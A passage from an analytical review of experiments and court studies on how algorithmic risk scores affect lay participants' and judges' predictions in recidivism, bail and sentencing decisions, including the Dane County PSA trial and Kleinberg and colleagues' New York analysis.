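Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, varied when 531 workers on Mechanical Turk saw a risk score. Each worker read 40 profiles of people sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were rearrested within three years. For the first 14 profiles, workers saw no score but learned the outcome after each answer. For the next 25, they saw a score but no outcomes. About half of the workers, chosen at random, saw the score along with the profile. The others answered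 first, then saw the score and could revise their answer. The score was a percentage from a regression model that was right 66% of the time and had an AUC of 0.70.

If people anchor on a score, those who see it at the start should end up closer to it. The opposite happened.

| Average distance from the score | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| First answers, before seeing the score | 18.8 |
| Answers from people who saw the score at the start | 16.1 |
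| Revised answers, after seeing the score | 13.3 |

People who saw the score at the start made predictions closer to it than people who had not seen it yet, so it influenced them. It influenced people more when they had committed to an answer before seeing it. Accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, at 57.4% and 57.6%.

Fogliato and his co-authors suggest that people who saw the score immediately may have wanted to show that they weren't just copying it, while those who had already answered felt free to accept it. People may also take being asked the same question twice as a sign that they should change their answer. A judge who writes down an estimate before opening the score report might not feel that pressure.

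The scores in this experiment were genuine, so it is unclear whether answering first would have protected Vaccaro's participants from false ones. The results do count against the idea that answering first makes people stubborn. Answering first did not improve accuracy here, although it did slightly in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment.

Fogliato and colleagues also looked for the racial difference that Green and Chen had reported and did not find it. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it influenced predictions for black and white people about equally. They had decided in advance to count only results with p below 0.001, so a modest difference might not have met the threshold. Unlike Green and Chen's, their model also used race as an input, to keep its risk estimates equally accurate for both groups. Still, the experiment was fairly large, and the size of the effect Green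 and Chen reported was already uncertain.

### Predicting rearrest at 40%

Participants in the Pennsylvania experiment estimated each person's likelihood of rearrest, from 0% to 100%, and said whether they thought the person had been rearrested. The two answers often conflicted. When participants put the risk below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest 26% of the time, rising to 44% for estimates between 40% and 49%. When they put the risk above 50%, they predicted no rearrest only 9% of the time. About a third of participants were always consistent.

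This habit lowers accuracy. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% risk, and a participant knows this. Predicting "no" for all of them is right 60 times. Predicting "yes" for 44 of them, chosen haphazardly, is right about

44 × 0.4 + 56 × 0.6 ≈ 51 times.

Half of the bonus depended on correct yes-or-no answers, so participants lost money this way. The researchers suggest that possible reasons include trouble with percentages, haste, and a feeling that missing a reoffender is the worse mistake. That feeling would be a good reason to use a cut-off below 50%, but most participants had no fixed cut-off. They might predict a rearrest for one person at 35% and none for another at 45%.

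The habit complicates any comparison that relies on yes-or-no answers. Lin and colleagues, for example, asked only for probabilities and counted everything above 50% as a "yes". When the Pennsylvania researchers converted their own participants' estimates in this way, the false positive rate was 40.8%, compared with 49.2% for the answers participants actually gave, and the false negative rate was 40.4%, compared with 32.0%. Converted answers therefore make participants look more lenient than they are when asked directly. Accuracy hardly changed (59.2%, compared with 57.6% for the direct answers) because almost half the people being judged were rearrested, so the extra "yes" answers participants gave when asked directly were right nearly as often as they were wrong. With violent arrests, at a base rate of 11%, most extra "yes" answers would be false alarms, and Lin and colleagues' participants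 might have done even worse than 60% if they had answered yes or no.

The comparison with the model changes too. With a cut-off of 50%, the model predicted a rearrest for 30% of people and was right 66.3% of the time. Participants who saw its scores predicted a rearrest for 58% and were right 57.5% of the time, a gap of almost nine points. The researchers also lowered the model's cut-off until it flagged as many people as the participants did. Its false positive rate was then 47.0% and its false negative rate 23.9%, which implies an accuracy of

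0.58 × 0.530 + 0.42 × 0.761 ≈ 0.63.

This leaves a gap of about five points. The rest of the original gap came from how readily people predicted reoffending, rather than how well they could tell who was riskier. The model was still clearly better at telling who was riskier, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.62 for people.

### Large revisions and few changed answers

Among participants who answered before seeing the score, it changed percentage estimates a lot but yes-or-no answers very little. Its average influence on the percentages was 0.37, but participants changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and their agreement with the model's implied yes or no rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%.

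Suppose someone first estimates 70% and the score is 40%. Moving 37% of the way to the score lowers the estimate to 59%, which is still a "yes". Only people who start close to their own cut-off will change their answer. These participants also saw only a percentage, so they had to work out whether the model's prediction was a yes or a no.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) used only yes-or-no answers and found one of the smallest effects. Through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, they recruited 103 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury. Participants read about 50 Broward defendants. For each one, they predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction with a note that the program was right 68% of the time. They could then change their answer.

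They changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. That sounds close to indifference, but 71.7% of the first answers already matched the advice, leaving only 1,458 disagreements. The advice reduced these by 290, or 20%. (Participants changed 340 answers to match the advice and 50 to contradict it, perhaps because they had reconsidered or clicked carelessly.)

Participants could still have gained a lot by following the program's predictions more often. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, while the program was right for 76% of the 50 defendants in this set, more than the 68% participants had read about. The 76% can be worked out from other figures. The program predicted that 18 defendants would reoffend, 24 actually did, and three quarters of its errors were missed reoffenders, which is possible only if it made 12 errors.

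In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the program were somewhat more willing to accept its advice when it predicted reoffending. The program predicted no reoffending in 1,149 of the disagreements, and the advice reduced these by 210, or 18%. It predicted reoffending in the other 309, and the advice reduced those by 80, or 26%. The researchers conclude that advice has more effect when it predicts no reoffending, because participants changed more answers after such advice, but there were also more disagreements of that kind to begin with.

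The difference was in the same direction but much larger in the Pennsylvania experiment. Participants whose first answer disagreed with the model's switched half of the time if its score implied a rearrest, but only 15% of the time if it implied none. Some of this must come from the habit of predicting a rearrest when the probability is 40%, since someone who does so has no reason to switch after seeing a score of 38%. Whatever the cause, low scores may prevent fewer unnecessary detentions than their accuracy would suggest.

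### Showing the score only when it might help

If people use risk scores poorly, one option is to control when they see them. Noti and Chen trained a second model to do this. It took the facts about a defendant, the risk score and the participant's first estimate, and predicted whether the score would be closer to the outcome than the estimate. The participant saw the score and could revise the estimate only if the model predicted that the score would be closer. Noti and Chen trained the model on 6,250 unaided predictions from Green and Chen's first experiment, then tested it on new participants, who each judged 50 defendants.

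They compared it with four alternatives: never showing the score, always showing it, showing it at random about a third of the time, and a "perfect" policy that used the real outcomes to show the score exactly when it was closer. The perfect policy is only an upper bound, since no court knows the outcome in advance.

| When participants saw the score | Share of predictions | Brier reward | Influence when shown |
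|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | |
| At random | About a third | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the learned policy chose | 37% | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| When it was closer to the outcome | 39% | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The score alone earned about 0.80. The learned policy did significantly better than always showing the score, while interrupting people much less often. Showing the score for a random third of defendants produced about 70% of the benefit of showing it for all of them.

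One reason is that people paid more attention to the score when it was rare. In the random condition, participants who happened to see the score less often followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect" and suspect that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it. People may also have read an occasional score as a sign that their first estimate was off. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, showing scores selectively would be risky in court, where a judge might take the absence of a score as approval.

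The benefit looks smaller against a constant forecast of 30%, which would have earned 0.780, practically the same as the learned policy. Noti and Chen also report that people using the policy beat the score by 0.622 to about 0.60 on a second measure, which is one minus the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. But this measure rewards extreme answers. Answering 0% for every defendant would have earned 0.674, the share of defendants who complied, which is more than even the perfect policy achieved.

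The training target has a similar weakness. Whenever a defendant complies, a guess of 0% is closer to the outcome than the score is, so the policy can learn to withhold scores that would have raised the average Brier reward. This may be why the policy reduced false positives so much, from 38.0% when the score was always shown to 22.9%, while raising false negatives from 41.8% to 51.4% (counting estimates above 30% as predictions of a violation). A policy trained to increase the expected reward would test the idea better.

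### Three people and one score

Juries and parole boards decide in groups, and discussion could make people either more critical of a score or more willing to accept it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups on Mechanical Turk. Everyone practised on defendants whose outcomes they learned, then judged six more from Broward County, for whom they were shown a yes-or-no prediction based on COMPAS. Groups normally had three members, who talked in a chatroom until they agreed.

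Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident when they overruled a wrong prediction. The chat logs suggest that the score gained influence because members used it as a starting point, and sometimes to break a tie when they disagreed. Groups whose members had approached earlier cases differently from one another relied on the score less, but were no more accurate.

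Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. This is weak evidence about the value of discussion, because COMPAS was right for only 56.7% of the 30 defendants the researchers drew on. If groups had adopted its prediction in an extra 10 cases out of 100, they would have gained about 5.7 correct answers and lost about 4.3, a net gain of 1.4. With roughly 550 predictions each from groups and individuals, the experiment could not have detected such a small gain. Groups' accuracy differed less between black and white defendants than individuals' accuracy did, which Chiang and colleagues count as fairer. Some people who waited too long for partners worked alone instead, so assignment to groups was not fully random.

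### Why the estimates of influence differ

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Experiment | What people saw | When | What they answered | How much they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro, false scores | Score from 0 to 10 | With the profile | Risk score | A third to two thirds of the way |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Yes or no | After a first answer | Yes or no | 7.6% of answers changed |
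| Fogliato and colleagues | Percentage | After a first answer | Percentage | 37% of the way |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Percentage | After a first answer | Yes or no | 10.2% of answers changed |
| Noti and Chen, always shown | Percentage | After a first answer | Percentage | 32% of the way |
| Noti and Chen, shown at random | Percentage | After a first answer | Percentage | 77% of the way |

The measured effect of showing people the score probably depends most on the answer format. Effects are small in experiments that count changed yes-or-no answers and larger in those that measure movement on a scale. The Pennsylvania experiment found both results in the same people.

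A score's visible influence also depends on how far it is from the person's first guess. A score can't change an answer that already agrees with it, and most of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants started out in agreement. Vaccaro's false scores were further from what people would otherwise have answered, so their influence was easier to see. A court whose judges already tend to agree with the tool would therefore see few decisions change after introducing it, even if the judges trusted it completely.

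Answering before seeing the score is a weaker explanation, and is unlikely to be what kept Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants from changing their minds. In the Pennsylvania experiment, participants disagreed with the model's yes-or-no prediction in 34.6% of cases, whether they saw the score at the start or after giving a first answer.

### What paid online tasks can settle

The remaining possible explanation is money, which researchers use to make people care about their answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI advice. Only 47 described both a base payment and a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amounts. The reviewers warn that payment can become participants' main motive, rather than the stakes of the imagined decision.

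Recidivism experiments that varied pay suggest that modest rewards for accuracy do not make people use advice more. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave one group 20 pence for each correct answer and took away 20 pence for each wrong one. These participants were no more responsive to the advice than those paid a flat fee. Heavier penalties for one kind of mistake changed people's first answers in the expected direction, so they had noticed the money, but did not make them more responsive to the advice either. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found a similar result with 493 participants. Paying twice as much for correctly predicting a rearrest as for correctly predicting none, or the reverse, had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the model.

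What did work was paying people to agree. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues offered two groups 10 pence for every answer that matched the advice, right or wrong, and the share of changed answers rose from 7.6% to about 14% in one group and 16% in the other. In the first of these groups, someone who went against the advice won 50 pence if right and lost 20 pence if wrong. With a chance p of being right, going against it pays better on average when

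0.5p − 0.2(1 − p) > 0.1,

which is true whenever p is above 43%. People who believed their first answer should have kept it, yet they gave in almost twice as often as people on a flat fee. They may have preferred a certain 10 pence, or taken the payment as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Each of these groups had only 20 members, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Rewards for accuracy may also have been too small or too poorly designed to test much. In the Pennsylvania experiment, copying the model's yes-or-no predictions would have earned about 20 cents more over the 12 cases graded that way. Vaccaro's participants received a $2 bonus only if they were right more than 65% of the time. If COMPAS's accuracy of 65.0% refers to the 40 defendants they saw, it was right about exactly 26, and a participant who always copied it would have just missed the bonus.

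People in the Pennsylvania experiment also worked fast, taking a median of 10 seconds per case and an average of 15, even though about 900 of the 1,438 who tried the task had already been excluded for failing attention checks. Leaving out the quickest answers did not produce any anchoring, so haste does not explain its absence. Haste could still explain some of the low accuracy and the mismatched answers.

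Results also vary between groups of workers who do nearly the same task. Unaided participants earned an average Brier reward of 0.750 in Green and Chen's second experiment but 0.719 in Noti and Chen's, which used the same defendants and the same website. That difference is larger than the gap between always showing the score and using the learned policy. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, because random assignment gives each condition a similar mix of careful and careless people. They are good evidence that yes-or-no answers hide many of the revisions people make to their predictions, but they are poor evidence of how much a judge would revise, and better-designed bonuses would probably not change that.

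Judges also consider more than the risk of reoffending when they sentence. Fogliato and colleagues had the real sentences for their Pennsylvania cases. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges had incarcerated 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the rearrest rates were almost the same, at 47% and 45%. The judges evidently responded to the seriousness of the offence, in line with the state's sentencing guidelines. A score could therefore change their estimates of risk considerably and still leave many of these sentences unchanged.

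## Judges with risk scores: hypothetical cases and court data

Online workers in the lay experiments mostly predicted arrests, whereas judges choose bail conditions or sentences. Researchers have used hypothetical cases, a randomised trial and court records to study how judges decide with and without risk scores. Like the online workers, judges respond to the scores without following them closely, but it is much harder to tell whether their decisions improve as a result.

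### The same risk information for a poorer and a richer defendant

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a hypothetical defendant to probation, jail or prison. The defendant had a drug conviction and posed a medium risk of reoffending. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, chosen at random, which differed only in the defendant's job and education and in whether they included risk assessment information. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree.

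The table gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison. The figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary with long extracts from the paper.

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Richer | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

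Averaged over the two defendants, the chance of incarceration was about 53% with or without the risk information. The information changed who went to jail but not how many, so the average alone would have shown no effect.

With about 85 judges per version, each change in the table is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence. The full reversal, a swing of 30.5 points, is nearly three times its standard error, which is more convincing. But the researchers had tentatively expected the defendant's status to matter equally with and without the risk information, and an unexpected result from a single vignette needs to be replicated.

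Their explanation is that poverty can make a crime seem less blameworthy, because the defendant had fewer chances in life, but can also make another crime seem more likely. In a survey they cite, eight out of ten judges thought a sentence should reflect both blame and risk. Risk information may lead judges to see poverty mainly as a sign of risk, much as Green and Chen's lay participants gave risk more weight in release decisions after seeing a score. Judges may also have read the same score as a sign of higher risk when the defendant was poor. The sentences alone don't show which happened.

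Skeem and colleagues think the effect is probably weaker in court, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved. They also chose a case in which either probation or incarceration would have been acceptable, because judges are most open to the influence of factors like social class in such cases. Their result is good evidence that risk information can change how judges treat other facts about a defendant, but the 15-point changes are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary cases.

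### A randomised trial in Dane County

Hypothetical defendants have no later record, so those sentences can't be judged right or wrong. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used real defendants and tested the PSA, the nine-factor bail score, at the first hearing after an arrest. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues say they believe it was the first randomised trial in real courts of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

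A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the three PSA scores, the facts about age and criminal history behind them, and a recommendation. The judge received no printout in odd-numbered cases. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which releases a person on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job, family and time in the area. The lawyers also had the printout when the judge did, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the trial's final report (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The printout could therefore also affect a hearing through their arguments.

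The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most detailed analyses are by Imai and colleagues and by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025). They cover 1,891 people from the first year and count only each person's first arrest in the study. The percentages below come from the case counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
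|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, when the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who had not seen the recommendation already agreed with it 70% of the time, so the printout did not cause most of the agreement among judges who had seen it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give the 70% figure for judges with the PSA.) The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which removed about 19% of the disagreements. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, a program's yes-or-no advice removed 20% of the disagreements among former jurors. The two figures are this close partly by luck, but most disagreements remained in both cases.

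As in the sentencing experiment, the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. Judges used it more when the printout recommended it and less when it did not, and the two changes cancelled out. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, their early account of the trial, also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case with the printout, an effect they describe as strong. If a court is mainly worried that similar defendants are treated differently, more uniform bail could be a benefit even if the predictions behind it are no better.

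The accounts of the trial leave the number of judges unclear. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe "the same human judge" deciding with and without the PSA, whereas Danser and colleagues call the officials who hold these hearings "Commissioners", in the plural. Either way, the trial probably included very few judges despite its large sample of defendants, and judges in another courthouse might respond quite differently.

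Having the same people decide cases with and without scores could also hide some of the scores' benefit. Green and Chen's participants made better first estimates after seeing scores for earlier defendants. A judge who learned from the printouts in the same way would also decide better without one, shrinking the difference between the two groups of cases. Imai and colleagues report evidence that earlier cases did not affect later ones. They also counted only first arrests, but a judge could still learn from one defendant's case and apply the lesson to the next.

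### What the null result rules out

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation makes it possible to work out how much it changed.

People who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should make up the same share of both groups, because the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with their behaviour. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is an error. So if correct signature bonds rise by one percentage point, needless cash bail must fall by one point. This gives

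change in all errors = change in signature bonds followed by an arrest − change in signature bonds not followed by one.

Among the 943 cases without the printout, 211 signature bonds led to a new arrest and 494 did not. Among the 948 with it, the numbers were 202 and 503. In percentage points, the change is

(21.31 − 22.38) − (53.06 − 52.39) ≈ −1.7,

or 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from 9 fewer errors to 5.5 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the defendants' characteristics and also find no significant change, overall or by race or sex.

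A result like this rules out a dramatic improvement, such as 15 fewer errors per 100 cases. It does not rule out the three or four extra correct predictions per 100 that copying a formula would have given the average online worker in Dressel and Farid's study. The real effect of the printout was likely to be smaller still, because judges changed so few decisions. Suppose it changed 5.6 decisions in every 100, and 65% of those became right while 35% became wrong. The net gain would be

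5.6 × (0.65 − 0.35) ≈ 1.7 errors per 100 cases.

This is a generous assumption, since cases where a judge and a score disagree tend to be harder than average. Even so, a trial would need roughly 70,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Dane County had 2,262 arrests in the first year of the trial, so the full 30 months would have produced fewer than 6,000. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered" and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The conclusion is sound, but the trial had enough cases to detect only large effects. It is not evidence against a small benefit, which is all a slightly more accurate adviser could be expected to produce.

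### The PSA without a judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if the court always followed the recommendation. They could only calculate a range of possible answers, because the outcome is missing whenever the judge required cash bail and the recommendation was a signature bond. Still, following the recommendation would clearly have produced more needless cash bail. They also report in the preprint that it would have produced significantly more errors in total for missed hearings and violent arrests.

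For new arrests of any kind, judges were clearly better than the PSA only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. If one regards the two errors as equally bad, the comparison is unsettled, and the claim in the paper's abstract that replacing the judge with the PSA "yields worse classification performance" is too strong for this outcome.

Much of the difference arises because the recommendations were more severe than the judges' decisions. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges without the printout required it in 25%. When most people would not be arrested again, an extra cash bail usually counts as an error, including when a judge orders it. Of the 238 people the judges gave cash bail without the printout, 53 had a new arrest. Some of the others may have avoided one only because of the bail or the time in jail.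 But unless at least half of the 238 would have been arrested on a signature bond, the judges would have made fewer errors by giving everyone a signature bond. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people, or 47 in a group of 943. Even if all 47 had been among the 238, only 100 of the 238 would have been arrested on a signature bond, which is less than half.

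So by this measure, both the judges and the recommendation probably did worse than a rule that ignores the defendant, just as most of Green and Chen's participants did worse than a constant forecast. But cash bail was not necessarily pointless. A judge who considers a violent crime much worse than a needless deposit would require cash bail even when the risk is well below 50%, and would therefore make more errors by this measure.

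The severity of the recommendation also comes from the county's own table rather than from the prediction. The table determines which scores lead to cash bail, and the county could have reserved it for the highest ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues' search for a better rule gives some support to that approach. They found that judges would do best to see the PSA only when both main scores are fairly high and the violence flag is on, although this would prevent only about one error per 100 cases. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. It too recommended cash bail too often, but that is a poor guide to what newer models would do with a full case file.

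### Why arrests did not change

Danser and colleagues analyzed the full trial with two years of follow-up. They again found modest changes in decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, judges gave a signature bond in 45% of cases with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group had a new arrest before their case ended. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

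They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. People with higher failure-to-appear scores missed hearings only slightly more often than people with lower scores, which is consistent with the PSA's modest AUCs in New Mexico. However, people with high scores may have spent more of the period in jail, which would have given them fewer chances to miss a hearing and made the score look less informative than it was.

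The other explanation is that bail decisions change the behaviour of only an estimated 5% of people. If that is right, better decisions can't reduce arrests much. Suppose the printout changes six decisions in every 100, and bail matters for one in 20 of the people concerned. The printout would then affect behaviour in three cases per 1,000, and not always for the better, since some of the changes were towards more lenient bail. No realistic trial could detect an effect that small. On this account, even a much more accurate score would have left the arrest rate about the same, although it could still have spared some people a needless deposit or time in jail.

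### A prediction and a recommendation

The printout gave judges scores predicting what a defendant was likely to do and a recommendation about how to respond. A trial that tests the two together cannot show which of them changed the judges' decisions.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail in Kentucky, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score. It compares cases in which judges received a lenient recommendation with similar cases in which they received none. The recommendation made judges more likely to be lenient. Albright's explanation is that judges can say they followed official advice if someone they release commits a violent crime.

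Interviews with judges fit this account. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. Such a judge may cite a score only when it supports the decision. Agreement between scores and decisions would then overstate how much the scores influenced the decisions.

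The lay experiments could hardly have found such an effect, because their participants mostly saw a prediction without advice about what to do and had no reputation to protect. If Albright is right, a court that wants to jail fewer people may achieve more by rewriting its table of recommendations than by buying a more accurate formula.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Court records contain far more decisions than any experiment, but they don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge jails 40 of them and releases 60, and 12 of the 60 (20%) are arrested again. If the judge chose at random, about 20% of the other 40 would also have been arrested if released. But if the judge noticed something that the records leave out, the rate among those 40 might have been 50%. The records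 would look the same in both cases, so a researcher who assumed a 20% rate would wrongly conclude in the second case that the judge had jailed 40 defendants who were no riskier than the 60 released.

Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm. It gets round this problem by using differences between judges. Courts in New York City assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, while a strict judge releases 80, 15 of whom miss court. An algorithm can pick the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes of all 90 are known, so if six of those ten missed court, jailing the ten would have left 80 released and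 12 missed hearings. The algorithm would then have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, without any guesses about defendants whom nobody released.

This works only for defendants whom at least the lenient judges release. For the rest, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have noticed. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

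The simulation also shows where the judges went wrong. They released defendants with very high predicted risk at about the same rate as those with moderate predicted risk. Strict judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk, rather than the next-riskiest people. Judges also relied too much on the current charge, often releasing high-risk defendants charged with minor offenses and jailing low-risk defendants charged with serious ones.

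These gains are much larger than anything in Dane County. However, Kleinberg and colleagues used boosted trees, a modern machine-learning method, and let the algorithm make every decision, while the Dane County judges received a simple points score and could ignore it. If judges accepted only 19% of an algorithm's changes, as in Dane County, and those changes were typical, the 24.7% reduction in crime would shrink to about 5%. The large simulated gains are therefore compatible with the trial's null result.

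Rambachan (2024), also summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, re-analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved results where they made such mistakes, but the effect of replacing every decision depended on how one weighs jail against crime. This conclusion is more cautious than the headline figures and probably safer.

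### Goals other than risk

The second obstacle is that judges weigh more than risk, as the Pennsylvania drug sentences showed. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem because their calculations leave out something the judge values. It is less serious for bail than for sentencing. Imai and colleagues note that New York law requires judges deciding bail to consider only the risk of a missed hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their gains remained when they allowed for judges' possible concern about defendants' jobs and marriages.

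Sentencing in Virginia shows how much the other goals can matter. In 2003 the state introduced a risk assessment that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over time. If judges were gradually handing their decisions over to the tool, one would expect its influence to have grown.

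Age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool implied, and being black was associated with longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated by simulation that if every judge had followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. In their working paper, they add that racial disparities might have increased slightly, but that the largest change would have been more incarceration of defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

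Youth is one of the best predictors of rearrest, as the two-input model for Broward County showed. It is also a traditional reason for mercy, because many people think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Judges in Virginia who were lenient with young defendants may have known that they were likely to reoffend. Counting those decisions as failed predictions would exaggerate how badly judges predict. It would also exaggerate how much a score could improve their decisions, because part of the score's accuracy comes from age, which judges have reasons to discount. In the experiment by Skeem and colleagues, poverty was similarly both a predictor of reoffending and a reason for leniency.

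The racial pattern is harder to justify by any legitimate goal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that it reflects bias towards one's own group, but this remains a hypothesis because the tool does not record everything a judge knows about a case. For the simulation, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Selective labels make this assumption doubtful. If, among people with the same score, judges sent the more dangerous ones to prison, following the tool would have led to more reoffending than the simulation indicates.

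Studies that compare courts before and after they introduce a tool report more favourable results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If half of defendants had gone to jail before, about 39% would have gone afterwards. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. One reason is that other practices can change at the same time. Around the time of the trial, Dane County also shortened the wait for a first hearing, sent more text reminders about court dates and issued more citations in place of arrests. A researcher making a before-and-after comparison could easily have attributed the effects of these changes to the PSA. The randomised trial avoided this problem because the other changes affected both groups.

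### Which overrides help

Judges often overrule risk scores in Dane County, in Virginia and in the bail courts that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied. In principle, these overrides could be judges' most useful contribution, because judges know things that the score leaves out. They could follow the score in ordinary cases and depart from it when that knowledge gives them good reason to.

Angelova and colleagues used random assignment to compare 62 judges who had algorithmic recommendations. A minority did better than the algorithm by overruling it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, to find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts to a model improved its predictions of the more successful judges'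 decisions but worsened its predictions for the less successful judges.

The more successful judges were less likely to release people whose case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Both groups had the additional information, and the difference in their success seems to come from which parts they used.

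With 62 judges, some of the apparent skill must be luck, so a court could not safely pick its best judges from one period's results. It may be more useful to learn which facts predict misconduct. If aggravating circumstances do, a tool's developers can add them, and judges would no longer need to overrule the tool for that reason. A court could also warn its judges about facts, such as a distant address, that seem more important than they are.

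The Dane County court data are better evidence about overrides than the lay experiments could provide, because judges may have relevant information that the score leaves out. Green and Chen's participants showed no special insight when they departed from a score, but the score already included everything that mattered in their vignettes. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the printout made judges better at choosing when to overrule its recommendation. Their results were similar whether the recommendation was cash bail or a signature bond.

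### From online participants to judges

The extra material in a case file could make judges predict better or worse than vignette readers. Angelova and colleagues' findings suggest that it helps some judges and misleads others. The current charge, which judges overrated in Kleinberg and colleagues' study, was also among the few facts in the Broward vignettes, so even a short case description can include a distracting fact.

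Demeanour and other impressions from the hearing probably make predictions worse on average. The best evidence comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. Releasing people according to that model led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. The model used only the recorded facts and applied the judges' usual priorities to everyone in the same way. Whatever made the judges depart from their usual pattern, whether a defendant's manner, a persuasive lawyer or tiredness, seems to have done more harm than good. Averaging helped Dressel and Farid's workers for a similar reason. An online experiment without these distractions would therefore make unaided judgment look better than it is in court, and the potential gain from a score look smaller.

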